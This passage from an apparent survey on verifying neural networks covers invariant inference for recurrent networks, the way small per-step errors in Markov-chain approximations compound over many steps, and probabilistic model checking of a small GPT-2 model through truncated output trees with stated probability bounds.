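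A network can also be verified without an automaton, so that the conclusion concerns the network itself. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) look for *invariants*, conditions on the hidden state that remain true from step to step. These reduce the problem to verifying a network without recurrence, which other tools can do. But the method requires access to the weights, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that it verifies a property only within a set time interval.

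### Small errors in a Markov model

For language models and agents, the property is often a probability, such as the chance of an unsafe action within T steps. One can calculate this exactly for a Markov chain, but small errors in the chain accumulate. Suppose that after every possible history, the chain's next-step distribution is within ε of the network's in total variation. One can then pair the random draws of the two models so that they differ with probability at most ε at each step. The paired runs stay identical for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, and identical runs either both contain the event or both lack it. The two probabilities of the event therefore differ by at most:

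1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

For ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this is about 18%. If ε is only an average over histories sampled from the network, the limit is Tε, or 20%. To keep the error below one percentage point over 200 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00005.

Suppose, as a worst case, that the network has a 0.1% chance of entering a permanent unsafe state at each step, but the chain has no such transition. The network then has an 18% chance of becoming unsafe within 200 steps, while the chain's probability is 0. A chain built by counting transitions could well contain this error, because 1,000 recorded steps would include no such transition 37% of the time. If the method also dropped transitions that occurred only once, it would miss this one 74% of the time. In other cases, the errors may cancel out or have no effect on the event in question.

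Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, avoid accumulating errors by copying a transformer's probabilities instead of estimating them. For each input, they build a tree of possible outputs, in which every branch has its exact probability under the model. They cut off tokens with a probability below 0.5%, paths with a total probability below 0.01%, and outputs longer than 20 tokens, and keep track of how much probability they have removed. For an event that concerns complete outputs, this gives:

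P(tree) ≤ P(model) ≤ P(tree) + probability cut off

They applied this to a small GPT-2 model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. A version trained on 15% of the data got every test sequence right when it always chose the most likely token. But on average, it assigned 9.3% of its probability to branches that the method had cut off, so sampling from the model could produce any of them.

Operations must also follow a fixed order, with shaping first and finishing last. The trees for a version trained on 10% of the data contained no wrongly ordered plans, but 15.5% of the probability had been cut off, so the true probability of a wrongly ordered plan could average anywhere from 0 to 15.5%. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that finding no violations in the tree does not prove there are none.

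The bound is more useful for showing that good behaviour is likely. For at least 97.1% of test parts, the version trained on 30% of the data had a probability of 90% or more of producing a correctly ordered plan. Any violation in the tree is an output of the model with a known probability, so there is no need to run the model again. For a version trained on 1% of the data, the most likely violation for one part began with grinding, a finishing operation, and had a probability of 0.35%.

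These trees are exact where they have branches, but they are not small, readable models of the transformer. Each covers a single input, and the trees for a larger model that generates molecules averaged 13,150 states. The cut-off probability can also be large. For the 90 prompts whose trees contained a valid molecule, complete outputs had a total probability of 24.8% on average, and valid molecules 8.4%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the probability of complete outputs went to invalid molecules, but this covers only the outputs they explored. By their bound, the average probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 8.4% to about 84%.
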